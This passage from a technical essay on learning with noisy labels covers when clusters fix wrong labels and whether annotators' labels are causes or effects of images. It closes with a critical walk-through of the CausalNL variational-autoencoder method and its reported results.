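If the smeared and the sharp 5s lie in the same cluster, the majority label for that cluster is 5, which corrects the labels of the smeared photographs too. Even a majority of 25 labels drawn at random from the cluster would be wrong only about 2% of the time. This works without knowing which photographs have unreliable labels or how unreliable those labels are, since only the average reliability matters.

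Once the cluster is named, the learner can infer the transition matrix. Every photograph that certainly shows a 5 is an anchor point, so the learner would discover the 80% rate among smeared 5s. This doesn't work for ambiguous photographs, because even if the learner knows the clean posterior, it has one equation with two unknown flip rates.

### Errors that outvote the truth

In the example, the majority label for the 5s becomes wrong once more than four sevenths of them (about 57%) are smeared. A learner with two clusters can do somewhat better by giving the name "8" to the cluster with the larger share of 8 labels, whether or not that share is a majority. If annotators record 55% of the 5s as 8s but only 5% of the 8s as 5s, then 55% of the labels in the cluster of 5s are 8s, compared with 95% in the cluster of 8s, so both clusters get the right name.

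The comparison works whenever the average flip rates of the two classes add up to less than one. Menon and colleagues place the same limit on the flip rates at a single input, but here it only has to hold on average over each cluster. If the averages add up to more than one, additional labels make the learner more confident in the wrong names. The calculation with 25 and 101 labels also assumed independent errors. If one annotator who confuses the two digits labelled most of a cluster, having many labels would offer much less protection against naming the cluster wrongly.

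### Classes that overlap

If the classes overlap heavily, the inputs may not form separate clusters. With class means of −0.5 and 0.5, the inputs are distributed almost exactly like a single normal class with a variance of 1.25. Between −2.5 and 2.5, where nearly all inputs fall, the two densities differ by at most 3%. Teicher's theorem still applies, but any split of the inputs into two classes depends almost entirely on the assumption that each class is exactly normal. If the true shapes deviate even slightly, the learner may recover the wrong classes, and more inputs will not help.

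Even if a learner knows which class lies on each side of the boundary, it can't determine the true labels of many individual inputs. Near the boundary, the clean posterior (the probability of each true label given the input) is close to one half, so labelling every input by its side is often wrong there. The learner would have to output the posterior instead, which is the quantity most sensitive to a wrong assumption about the shape of the classes.

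### Clusters that follow something else

Real images can form clusters that closely match their true classes. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) grouped images without using their labels. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, and trained 50 small classifiers to put each image in the same cluster as its near neighbours. They then combined the 50 results. The clusters matched the true classes for 99.3% of images on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and for 70.4% on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave the method the number of classes and, for the evaluation, used the true labels to match each cluster to its best-fitting class.

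Noisy labels could probably have supplied the class names for CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues' crowd workers were usually right, and each class has 5,000 training images, so a majority vote within each class would be very reliable. The resulting labels would be much more accurate than the workers' own.

This success does not come from the distribution of CIFAR-10 images alone. Lowe and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their study because its training data includes the kinds of images found in all the commonly used test datasets. *CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, raises a related concern that features from networks trained with category labels or captions may already contain information about the classes. Results also vary a lot between datasets. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) searches for the grouping of images that simple classifiers can separate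 most clearly, on the theory that human categories have this property. On 5 of 26 datasets, its accuracy came close to that of a simple classifier trained with labels on the same kind of features.

One reason for the variation is that people sometimes put very different-looking things in one class. Baydar and Akbas reached only 74% accuracy on CIFAR-20, which merges 100 categories into 20 broad ones. Its class of outdoor scenes combines clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. When they replaced each image's near neighbours with images that truly belonged to its class, the accuracy of their method's first stage rose from 71% to 97%. The method could therefore have learned the classes, but resemblance between images was a poor guide to them.

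Clusters can also follow a real property of the images other than the one the learner wants. Lowe and colleagues tried their method on photographs of house numbers and noticed that the clusters corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits than to the central digit. This informal observation fits Yao and colleagues' causal graph, since a cluster could reflect Z, which includes the font, as easily as the digit Y.

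*Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023) groups the same 9,532 photographs of people doing things by action, location or mood, depending on a criterion that the user writes in words. A photograph of someone reading in a restaurant has a correct place in each grouping, so its true label depends on the criterion, which the photographs alone can't determine.

Noisy labels can reveal a mismatch of this kind but may not fix it. If each cluster of house numbers shares a font and contains all ten digits, the recorded labels within a cluster will be very mixed, and replacing them all with the majority label would destroy information they contain. A mismatch can also be harder to detect. If the smeared 5s formed a cluster of their own, 80% of its labels would be 8, and the learner would confidently give the whole cluster the wrong label.

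## Is an annotator's label a cause or an effect of the input?

People use the word "label" for two different things. In the house-number example, the digit on the plate (Y) helped produce the photograph, but the annotator recorded a digit (Ỹ) after looking at the photograph. The learner is given Ỹ but never Y. Unlabelled inputs are supposed to help when the label causes the input, which is true of the digit on the plate but not of the annotator's digit.

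### Which way the arrows point

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a simple test. If digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, then the image is a cause of the annotation. Suppose someone retouches a photograph so that a 5 looks like an 8. The annotator will probably record an 8, but the plate on the door still reads 5. Leaving out lighting and the other influences on the picture, the causal graph is a chain:

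Y → X → Ỹ

Whether a label is a cause or an effect of a medical image can depend on how the label was made. Castro and colleagues consider magnified photographs of skin lesions. A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a piece of the tissue, gives a diagnosis that would not change if someone edited the photograph. They treat the biopsy result as a stand-in for the cancer itself, which affects how the lesion looks, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. Doctors also sort lesions by eye into "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant". Predicting this label is causal, even though the images and the disease are the same, because doctors base it on how the lesion looks.

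In their other example, a specialist outlines a prostate tumour on a scan for radiotherapy. The outline depends on the scan's content, resolution and contrast, but redrawing it would not change the scan.

| Image | What the model predicts | Would editing the image change it? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | Digit on the plate | No | Anticausal |
| House number | Digit the annotator records | Yes | Causal |
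| Skin lesion | Biopsy result | No | Anticausal |
| Skin lesion | Doctor's verdict by eye | Yes | Causal |
| Prostate scan | Hand-drawn outline of the tumour | Yes | Causal |

Labels that do not depend on the image, such as biopsy results, can also cause problems. Doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the images with biopsy results are not typical of all lesions. Castro and colleagues warn that semi-supervised learning can reduce accuracy when class proportions differ between the labelled and unlabelled images.

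The CIFAR-10 pictures are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, call the dataset anticausal because its makers collected the images according to ten predefined classes. They apply a different criterion to Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites, which they call causal because the image determines the class, although their own statistical test classified it as anticausal. In both datasets, the kind of object photographed affects how the picture looks, whether it is a coat or a deer. If the datasets differ in causal direction, the reason must be how their makers obtained the pictures and labels.

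### The extra arrow from the true label

Yao and colleagues' 2021 causal graph for house numbers also has an arrow straight from Y to Ỹ, which means that the digit on the plate affects the recorded label by some route other than the photograph. They justify the arrow by saying that annotators relied on both the images and "the range of predefined digit numbers". But that range is the same for every plate, so knowing it doesn't help an annotator tell which digit is on a particular plate. If annotators see only the photograph, the arrow does not belong in the graph.

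In many experiments, a direct arrow from the true label Y to the noisy label does belong in the graph. To create artificial noise, researchers usually write a program that takes each image's reference label and changes it with some probability, which may depend on the image. Such a program reads Y directly. Yao and colleagues say that their graph applies to instance-dependent noise made this way, and it clearly does. A method that relies on the direct arrow could therefore do well on artificial noise and still have the wrong model of human annotators.

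### What a label adds to the photograph

In the chain without the extra arrow, the photograph screens off the plate from the annotator. Once we know X, learning Y tells us nothing more about Ỹ. The transition matrix then simplifies:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) = P(Ỹ = j | X = x)

The true class i no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every row of the matrix is the same. For example, if a worn 5 and a worn 8 on two houses produce identical photographs, an annotator who has only the photographs is no more likely to record an 8 for the house that really has one.

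Take a photograph that gets the label 8 from 70% of annotators. With identical rows, a true 8 gets the label 8 with probability 0.7, and so does a true 5. The equation for the noisy posterior becomes

0.7 = 0.7 · P(Y = 1 | x) + 0.7 · P(Y = 0 | x)

which is true whatever the clean posterior is. The two flip rates are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to exactly one, so Menon and colleagues' formula for the clean posterior gives zero divided by zero.

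Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion for a single label:

P(Y = i | x, Ỹ = j) = P(Y = i | x) · Tᵢⱼ(x) / P(Ỹ = j | x) = P(Y = i | x)

Anyone who already knew the clean posterior for this photograph would learn nothing about the plate from the annotator's answer.

This conflicts with a common assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), for example, requires the flip rates to add up to less than one at every input, so that the noisy label still carries information about the true label once the input is known. Annotators who see only the photograph cannot meet this requirement for ambiguous photographs, even though their labels can easily be right on average.

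Suppose half the photographs of each digit are sharp, and annotators always read those correctly. The other half are so blurred that 5s and 8s look alike, and annotators call 70% of them 8s. Overall, annotators mislabel 15% of the 8s and 35% of the 5s, so the labels are informative about the digits. Among the blurred photographs, though, the labels carry no information about which ones show an 8. Such labels would still be good enough to tell which of two clusters is the 5s and which is the 8s, since that only requires them to be reliable on average.

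Some noise models assume identical rows. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes models that draw the recorded label from a distribution that depends only on the input, and generalizes them by giving each annotator a separate distribution. The annotators can then disagree with one another, but the true class still affects their labels only through the input. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) divides inputs into clear ones, which always get the correct label, and confusing ones, for which the recorded label is independent of the true label. A careful annotator who sees only the photograph would behave this way.

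### Clear photographs and informed annotators

The rows don't have to be identical if the photograph leaves no doubt about the digit. If x certainly shows a 5, the rows for other digits describe cases that never happen, so we can fill them with any numbers. Such a photograph is called an anchor point.

Even here, the label adds nothing for someone who can already tell which digit the photograph shows. But a learner at the start of training cannot tell, and needs labels to learn what 5s look like. By the screening-off result, a label is redundant *given the clean posterior*, which the learner is still trying to find.

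In Yao and colleagues' 2021 method, one network infers the true digit from the photograph alone. They justify leaving out the noisy label by assuming that it is independent of the true label given the photograph, because images contain enough information to predict the true label. This assumption is compatible with the direct arrow between the labels in their graph when the photograph is clear, but not when it is ambiguous, because the arrow would then make the noisy label a useful extra clue.

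The other exception is an annotator who knows something that isn't in the photograph. Suppose that a photograph alone gives an 8 a probability of 0.45, and that the annotator looks up the house in an address register and records the right digit 90% of the time. The label will then be 8 with probability

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46

and when it is 8, the plate really has an 8 with probability 0.405 / 0.46, or 88%. The same label from someone who had seen only the photograph would have left the probability at 45%.

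Castro and colleagues give medical examples of annotators using outside knowledge. A radiologist's report may rest partly on blood tests, which can matter more than the scan. Someone who knows how advanced a tumour is may draw its boundary differently, which adds an arrow from the cancer to the outline in the causal graph. Predicting the outline is still a causal task, because the outline remains an effect of the scan. Sellers on shopping websites usually know the garment itself, not just its picture, so labels taken from their descriptions probably contain outside knowledge too. The same happens if annotators see a whole photograph and the learner gets only a small crop.

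Extra knowledge makes labels more valuable, but it doesn't make the transition matrix identifiable, because the learner would still have to find out how often annotators used the register and for which photographs.

### What class-conditional noise requires

Under class-conditional noise, the photograph makes no difference to the recorded label once the true label is known. For annotators who see only the photograph, the true label makes no difference once the photograph is known. Suppose that both hold, and that some photographs x could show either a 5 or an 8. Then, for every recorded digit j,

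P(Ỹ = j | Y = 5) = P(Ỹ = j | X = x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = 8)

Suppose annotators see only the photograph, and their labels have class-conditional noise. If a photograph could show either a 5 or an 8, they would have to label all 5s and all 8s with the same probabilities, including the sharp ones, and their labels could not distinguish the two digits. So if their labels are useful, no photograph can be ambiguous between digits that have different error rates.

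Class-conditional noise is much more natural when the label is produced from the true class without using the image. A clerk who copies house numbers from a register and sometimes hits the wrong key would produce this kind of noise, as would a program that flips reference labels at fixed rates.

People who label pictures by looking at them are in nearly the opposite situation, so Wei and colleagues unsurprisingly found different errors for different kinds of deer pictures. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a similar test on Clothing1M, which also rejected the hypothesis that the noise is independent of the input.

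### Do unlabelled inputs say anything about the annotator?

The chain from plate to photograph to recorded label has three parts: how common each digit is, P(Y); how digits produce photographs, P(X|Y); and how annotators respond to photographs, P(Ỹ|X). By the independent mechanisms principle, none of these contains information about the others. P(X) can still contain information about P(Y|X), since both depend on the first two parts, but it should contain none about how annotators respond.

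If an annotation company hires less careful staff, the probability of each label given a photograph, P(Ỹ|X), changes while the photographs stay the same. Unlabelled photographs may therefore help a learner work out which photographs show the same digit, but not where annotators will make mistakes. They could improve its predictions of the digits even if they don't improve its predictions of the annotators' labels.

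Castro and colleagues apply this reasoning to outlines drawn on scans. They argue that a model trained on such outlines learns to imitate the person who drew them, and that more scans without outlines give no information about how that person draws. They see very little hope that unlabelled scans can fundamentally improve such a model, though they add that unlabelled data can still stabilize an imperfect one. They also say they knew of no systematic comparison of causal and anticausal tasks in medical imaging.

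In practice, methods that use unlabelled scans have been quite successful at drawing outlines. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CauSSL*, take this success as a challenge to the causal argument. They propose a graph with extra variables for the predictions of two networks that help train each other. They argue that with enough unlabelled scans and good enough predictions, the problem becomes close to an ordinary supervised one. They report that making the two networks more independent of each other consistently improved results on three medical datasets.

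The graph in *CauSSL* describes the training procedure well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. For an unlabelled scan, each network computes its prediction from the scan and from what it learned earlier, so the prediction contains no new observation of how the specialist draws outlines. If the predictions are good, something must already connect the scans to the outlines. *CauSSL* doesn't explain that connection, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) still describes it as a major challenge to understand theoretically how unlabelled data help here.

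### Annotators who learned from true labels

Read strictly, the principle also implies, absurdly, that there is no point in collecting labels. The clean posterior, P(Y|X), depends only on the first two pieces of the chain, so if the annotators' behaviour were independent of both, it would contain no information about the clean posterior.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues reason that annotators have learned the task from correctly labelled examples before they start work. An annotator who has seen many digits with their correct labels acquires knowledge, θ, of what each digit looks like. Given a new photograph, the annotator uses this knowledge to choose a digit with probability P_θ(Ỹ|X), which approximates the clean posterior. So if P(X) contains information about the clean posterior, it should also contain some about the annotator's labels. The paper uses this reasoning to justify testing for causal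 direction with noisy labels instead of true ones.

The argument is convincing within its scope, but it doesn't change the identical rows. The annotator learned what 5s look like in general, not what is on this particular plate, so the recorded label is still independent of the digit on the plate given θ and the photograph. The annotator's training breaks the independence between two *mechanisms*, the one that turns digits into photographs and the one that turns photographs into recorded labels.

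It may also explain the success with medical scans. Specialists learn anatomy before they draw outlines, and the patient's real anatomy helped produce the scan. To the extent that their outlines follow the real boundary of an organ or tumour, scans without outlines could help a model find that boundary.

The strength of the connection depends on what the annotators learned. Someone who has only seen 7s with a crossbar may consistently label plain 7s as 1s. That person's labels would contain a lot of information about the true digits but be wrong for photographs of plain 7s. Annotators' training can explain why their labels are better than guesses, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels.

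P(X) can also affect an annotator's labels independently of the true labels. People tend to group things that look alike to them, and what looks alike depends partly on what they have seen before. If annotators sorted photographs of house numbers by general appearance, clusters of the photographs could predict their labels well even where the labels had little to do with the digits. Agreement between clusters and recorded labels is therefore weaker evidence about the true labels than it seems.

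### When the reference labels are annotations too

Anyone who doubts a house-number label could in principle check it against the plate on the house. CIFAR-10 labels have no comparable physical record to check. The dataset's makers searched the web for each class name and paid students to remove the wrong pictures. Wei and colleagues therefore counted their crowd workers' errors by comparing the workers' judgements with the students'.

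If "true label" means the reference label, the graph changes. The picture now influences both labels:

Y ← X → Ỹ

The two labels are again independent given the picture, provided the two groups worked separately and had no other information. The rows of the transition matrix are therefore also identical, so we can't use identical rows to determine whether the true label is a cause or an effect of the input. But the case for using unlabelled pictures changes, because a reference label that people wrote after seeing the picture is an effect of it. If "true label" means the animal that stood in front of the camera, the original chain applies again, but nobody has recorded that animal's species except by looking at the picture.

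Some researchers avoid choosing a direction. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes two views, that the digit in the writer's mind causes the image and that the image causes the label, and proposes instead that hidden factors cause both the image and the label. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) also has hidden factors, such as the shapes and positions of a digit's strokes, that produce the image and the label separately. In that model, damaging the camera's sensor changes the image but not the label. This is right if the label is the digit the writer intended, but not if an annotator has to choose the label from the damaged image.

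The same paper treats each label in a dataset as a possibly noisy observation and the true label as never observed, so the dataset alone cannot show whether its labels are corrupted. The causal direction also depends on facts from outside the dataset about where the labels came from, as *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* argues for language tasks.

Castro and colleagues leave open whether an experienced doctor's labels for skin lesions can stand in for the disease if they are nearly identical to the biopsy results. If they can, predicting them is an anticausal task. The answer would hardly matter for most lesions, because a model that predicts the doctor's label also predicts the biopsy result. It would matter for the few lesions where the two differ, such as a melanoma that looks harmless. The doctor labels that lesion "benign", and a model that reproduces the label misses the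 cancer.

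## How does a causal generative model infer the true labels?

In 2021, Yao and colleagues built a method called CausalNL from their causal graph for house numbers. Some of its neural networks model the process in the graph, which leads from a digit to a photograph and an annotator's label. Other networks learn to work backwards from a photograph to the digit that probably caused it.

The graph gives the factorization

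P(X, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | Y, X)

CausalNL fixes the first two factors in advance. It treats all classes as equally common, and it represents Z, which stands for lighting, font and so on, as a short list of independent numbers with a standard normal distribution. There are 25 of these numbers in most of the experiments. The other two factors are neural networks, and training looks for the settings that make the observed photographs and recorded labels as probable as possible. Since Y and Z are latent, the probability of one photograph with its recorded label adds up every way in which the pair could have come about:

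p(x, ỹ) = Σ_y ∫ P(y) · P(z) · p(x | y, z) · p(ỹ | y, x) dz

The sum over ten digits is easy to compute, but the integral over every possible list of 25 numbers has no formula when p(x | y, z) is a neural network. CausalNL uses a variational autoencoder to avoid computing the integral exactly.

### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network that approximately rebuilds the input from the code. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A code of 25 numbers can't hold all of that, so training favours codes that keep the information most useful for rebuilding the picture.

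Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made both the encoder and the decoder probabilistic. The encoder, q(z | x), gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder, p(x | z), gives a distribution over inputs for each code. The decoder is also a generative model, since it can turn a random code drawn from a fixed distribution p(z) into a new picture.

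Training would ideally maximise log p(x), but this contains the same kind of integral. Kingma and Welling instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, called the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term averages over codes drawn from the encoder and is high if the decoder can rebuild x from them. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are equal. It penalizes codes that contain specific information about x. If p(z) is standard normal, a number in the code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 to the penalty. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but it also gives the decoder no information about x.

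The gap between the two sides of the inequality is another KL divergence, between the encoder's output and the correct distribution of codes given x. Improving the encoder therefore raises the bound. Suppose the hidden variable is a digit, 5 or 8, each with probability one half. The decoder gives a photograph a probability of 0.006 if the digit is 8 and 0.002 if it is 5. The photograph's overall probability is then 0.004, whose logarithm is −5.52, and by Bayes' rule the digit is an 8 with probability 75%. The bound is −5.67 if the encoder outputs 50% for an 8, and rises to −5.52 if it outputs 75%. Training can therefore get the encoder to apply Bayes' rule to the decoder's model of the photographs, without any correct labels.

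Training adjusts the networks in small steps, which requires calculating how a small change in the encoder's mean μ and spread σ would affect the result. Kingma and Welling draw random noise ε first and then compute the code z = μ + σε, so z is a smooth function of μ and σ.

Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) added a class to the hidden variables in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*. Their model, M2, shares the factors P(Y), P(Z) and P(X | Y, Z) with CausalNL and learns from a few correct labels and many unlabelled inputs. For handwritten digits, Y is meant to capture the digit and Z the writing style. CausalNL has no correct labels to learn from, so it adds a fourth factor for the noisy labels.

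### The four networks

CausalNL has two encoders and two decoders.

| Network | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Label encoder, q(Y \| X) | Photograph | Probability of each digit |
| Style encoder, q(Z \| Y, X) | Photograph and inferred digit | Mean and spread of each number in Z |
| Image decoder, p(X \| Y, Z) | Inferred digit and Z | Redrawn photograph |
| Label decoder, p(Ỹ \| Y, X) | Inferred digit and redrawn photograph | Probability of each recorded label |

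The label encoder is the classifier that remains in use after training. The label decoder is a network that represents the transition matrix T(x). Given one photograph with each digit in turn, it outputs the rows of the matrix.

In the graph, the annotator's label depends on the original photograph, but the algorithm gives the label decoder the redrawn one. If an annotator misread a digit because of a small scratch that was lost in the redrawing, the label decoder cannot connect the mistake with the scratch.

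### The training objective

For a photograph x with recorded label ỹ, the lower bound now has four terms:

E[log p(x | y, z)] + E[log p(ỹ | y, x)] − KL(q(Y | x) ‖ P(Y)) − E[KL(q(Z | y, x) ‖ P(Z))]

The first term rewards the networks for redrawing the photograph accurately from the inferred digit and Z. In practice, it is the negative of the average absolute difference between the original and redrawn pixel values. The second term rewards them for predicting the annotator's label. The third penalizes digit probabilities that differ from the assumed class frequencies. CausalNL assumes all ten digits are equally common, so this term pulls each prediction towards 10% per digit. The fourth penalizes information in Z.

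In the paper's supplement, Yao and colleagues multiply the terms by separate weights: 0.1 for each of the first two, 0.00001 for the third and 0.01 for the fourth. The weighted sum is no longer a lower bound on the probability of the data, so it is only loosely true that training fits the causal model by maximum likelihood. The third weight is so small that the assumption of equal class frequencies has almost no effect. With ten digits, the penalty for a completely certain prediction is log 10, or 2.3, in the original bound and 0.000023 after weighting. Yao and colleagues chose the small weight because they process 128 images at a time, which they considered too few to estimate the class distribution well.

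### Why Z has to be small

None of the four terms compares the inferred digit with a true one. Y may still come to represent the digit because the image decoder can use only the information in Y and Z. If Z had thousands of numbers, it could describe the whole photograph, including the digit, and the decoder would not need Y. A much smaller Z cannot hold all that information, so the decoder can redraw the photographs more accurately if Y distinguishes ten kinds of them. Yao and colleagues conclude that a small Z forces Y to carry useful information about the class.

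Hope, Abdrakhmanova and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints*, found that the size of Z can greatly affect accuracy. They trained M2 on points from two interlocking crescents, with six correct labels and 994 unlabelled points. It classified 98.1% of points correctly when Z had two numbers, but only 80.6% when Z had 14. The smaller Z's limited space can't fully explain the difference, because each point has just two coordinates and even that Z could have stored them completely. Hope and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger model learning complicated structure that doesn't help to predict the label.

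"Forces" is also too strong when there are no labels. Willetts, Doherty and colleagues (2018) report in *Semi-unsupervised Learning of Human Activity using Deep Generative Models* that M2 can then end up ignoring Y, either giving every input the same class probabilities or putting all inputs in one class. They say this happens when the networks are powerful enough to reach a good value of the bound without using the class.

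Even if the decoder uses Y, Y may not encode the digit. The first term measures pixel error, and turning a 5 into an 8 changes only a few strokes, while changing the plate from white to blue changes most of the picture. If Z is too small to describe both digit and colour, Y's ten values would probably reduce the pixel error more by encoding ten colour schemes than by encoding the ten digits. Lowe and colleagues' clusters of house-number photographs followed colour and font more than the digit, which suggests that this is a real danger.

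### From cluster numbers to classes

Even if Y separates the digits perfectly, it's still only a cluster number. The photographs of 5s might get Y = 3 and the photographs of 8s Y = 0. Renumbering the clusters in all four networks at once leaves every term of the objective unchanged. That includes the second term, even though it involves the recorded labels, because the label decoder can learn that cluster 3 usually receives the label 5.

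Yao and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to pick some examples with reliable labels and match the cluster numbers to those labels. CausalNL does this continuously during training, using a technique from *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018).

Co-teaching relies on the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns that hold for many examples before they memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, an example whose recorded label disagrees with the network's prediction, and so has a high loss, is therefore more likely to be mislabelled. Han and colleagues train two networks together. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, and the *other* network trains on them. A single network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its own mistakes. Two networks that start from different random settings make somewhat different mistakes,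 so each can filter out some of the other's.

Each network reduces the share of examples it keeps from nearly all to one minus the noise rate over the first ten passes through the data. With 45% noise and batches of 128, each network would keep about 122 examples per batch in the first pass and 70 from the tenth pass on. The method therefore needs an estimate of the noise rate, which CausalNL also takes as an input. When Han and colleagues tested other settings on handwritten digits with 45% noise, accuracy was 87.6% when they discarded 45% of the examples, 97.9% when they discarded about 56%, and 69.5% when they discarded about 68%. They left a theoretical guarantee to future work.

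Low loss is a less reliable sign of a correct label when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose again that annotators record 80% of smeared 5s as 8s. A network that has learned this pattern gives a smeared 5 an 80% probability of being labelled 8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, so it is 0.22 for a smeared 5 wrongly labelled 8 and 1.61 for one correctly labelled 5. Co-teaching would then keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones. The generative part of CausalNL could counteract this if smeared 5s are easier to redraw as 5s than as 8s. The first term of the objective would then push the label encoder towards 5.

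The co-teaching loss also fits awkwardly into the theory. Kingma and colleagues had noticed that M2's classifier learned nothing from the correct labels, because the classifier appeared only in the part of the objective for unlabelled inputs, so they added an ordinary classification loss. Hope and colleagues object that neither the generative model nor the inference model justifies that loss. The same objection applies to CausalNL, where the co-teaching loss gives Y its meaning but comes from outside the causal model.

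### One training step

CausalNL keeps two copies of all four networks so that the label encoders can teach each other. Suppose a batch of 128 photographs contains a smeared 5 that an annotator recorded as an 8. In each copy, the training step goes as follows:

1. The label encoder looks at the photograph and predicts a digit, say 5.
2. The style encoder takes the photograph and the predicted digit and produces Z, which might describe a blue plate, a thin font and a smear.
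3. The label encoder computes its loss for all 128 recorded labels and passes the examples with the lowest losses to the other copy, whose label encoder trains on them. Since the prediction for this photograph was 5 and the recorded label is 8, its loss is high and the selection probably leaves it out.
4. The image decoder redraws the photograph from the digit and Z.
5. The label decoder takes the redrawn photograph and the digit and predicts what the annotator recorded. If it has learned that smeared 5s often get the label 8, it predicts 8 with high probability.
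6. The method computes the four weighted terms and adjusts all four networks to improve their sum.

The sixth step therefore still uses a discarded photograph. The networks can learn from it what 5s look like and how annotators misread them, whereas plain co-teaching ignores it in that pass.

In the experiments on artificial noise, Yao and colleagues make 150 passes through the training data, then keep only the label encoder of the first copy.

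### What the label encoder leaves out

CausalNL infers the true label from the photograph alone, using the encoder q(Y | X). The recorded label Ỹ is also a clue to the true one during training, so the natural encoder would be q(Y | Ỹ, X). CausalNL leaves Ỹ out partly to save computation and partly because new photographs come without recorded labels.

This approximation makes no difference if annotators saw only the photograph, but it matters if they had outside knowledge. In the earlier example of an annotator with an address register, the probability that the digit is an 8 is 88% if the annotator recorded an 8 and 8% if the annotator recorded a 5. An encoder that ignores the recorded label must give the same answer in both cases. The ideal answer is the weighted average of the two probabilities, 0.46 × 88% + 0.54 × 8%, which is the clean posterior of 45%. But the lower bound averages logarithms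 of probabilities, so even if both decoders were perfect, the unweighted bound would be highest at an answer of about 41%.

Yao and colleagues point out that the approximation isn't necessary. One could train the fuller encoder q(Y | Ỹ, X) along with a separate network for the noisy posterior, and combine them for a new photograph:

q(Y | X) = Σᵢ q(Y | Ỹ = i, X) · q(Ỹ = i | X)

In the register example, this average gives back the correct 45%.

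### Two moons and a missing theorem

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method on two moons, a standard test with two crescents of points. They gave 45% of the points wrong labels, with an error rate that varied from point to point, and used a single number for Z. In their plots, CausalNL recovers the two crescents, while co-teaching alone and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, fail.

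The example suits the method unusually well because each crescent is a slightly fuzzy curve. Z can be a single number that gives a point's position along the curve, while Y identifies which curve the point is on. Nobody knows how many dimensions Z should have for photographs of house numbers or animals.

Even here, the restriction on Z doesn't force Y to represent the true label. An image decoder could draw the left crescent for negative values of Z and the right crescent for positive ones. With a steep enough jump between them, it would put almost no points in the gap and could match the distribution of the points arbitrarily closely. Y could then be a coin toss unrelated to the data, and the model would still fit the recorded labels, because the label decoder could learn the noisy posterior directly from the points. In practice, the model labels the crescents correctly because of the co-teaching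 loss and because networks tend to learn smoother functions than this decoder, but neither is part of the causal graph.

Yao and colleagues write that modelling P(X | Y, Z) "encourages" identifiability. They don't prove a theorem that rules out rival models such as the one with the coin toss, and they leave identifiability results to future work.

### The original results

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues used a program to add instance-dependent noise to four image datasets, then compared CausalNL with eight other training methods. The table shows the percentage of test images each method classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

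| Dataset | CausalNL, 20% noise | Best other method, 20% noise | CausalNL, 50% noise | Best other method, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 90.84 | 91.58 | 78.19 | 68.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.06 | 94.08 | 85.41 | 68.95 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 81.47 | 81.03 | 77.39 | 50.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.47 | 38.91 | 32.13 | 24.15 |

With 20% noise, CausalNL was about level with the best alternative on three of the datasets. Its advantage appeared when half the labels were wrong and was largest on CIFAR-10, at 27 percentage points. The size of that lead is uncertain because CausalNL's CIFAR-10 result is 77.39% in a 2022 revision of the paper but 67.39% in the conference version, *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning under Structural Causal Models*. The lower figure would still put CausalNL 17 points ahead.

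On Clothing1M, whose labels contain real errors, CausalNL reached 72.24% accuracy. The runner-up, a method that assumes class-conditional noise, reached 70.97%, and ordinary training reached 68.88%. CausalNL's 1.3-point lead is much smaller than its leads on artificial noise. Yao and colleagues give no measure of variation for this dataset, so it's hard to say how much of the lead is due to chance.

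### Does high accuracy show that labels cause inputs?

Yao and colleagues infer from the results on artificial noise that CausalNL must have captured how the data were generated, and therefore that "Y should be a cause of X for all these datasets". In their conclusion, they say more generally that Y can usually be considered a cause of X in classification problems.

The experiments don't establish that CausalNL does well only when labels cause inputs, so its good results don't show that labels cause inputs. A model that draws the label first can also fit data in which the input came first, because the joint distribution can be factored in either order. Yao and colleagues did not train a comparable model in which inputs cause labels.

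The higher accuracy also has other possible explanations. CausalNL includes co-teaching and has more parameters than its competitors, and no experiment isolates the contribution of the generative part. Yao and colleagues trained it on randomly cropped and mirrored images, but followed the original papers' settings for the other methods. The artificial noise made the direct arrow from Y to Ỹ correct by construction, which favours CausalNL's model of the noise whether or not Y causes X.

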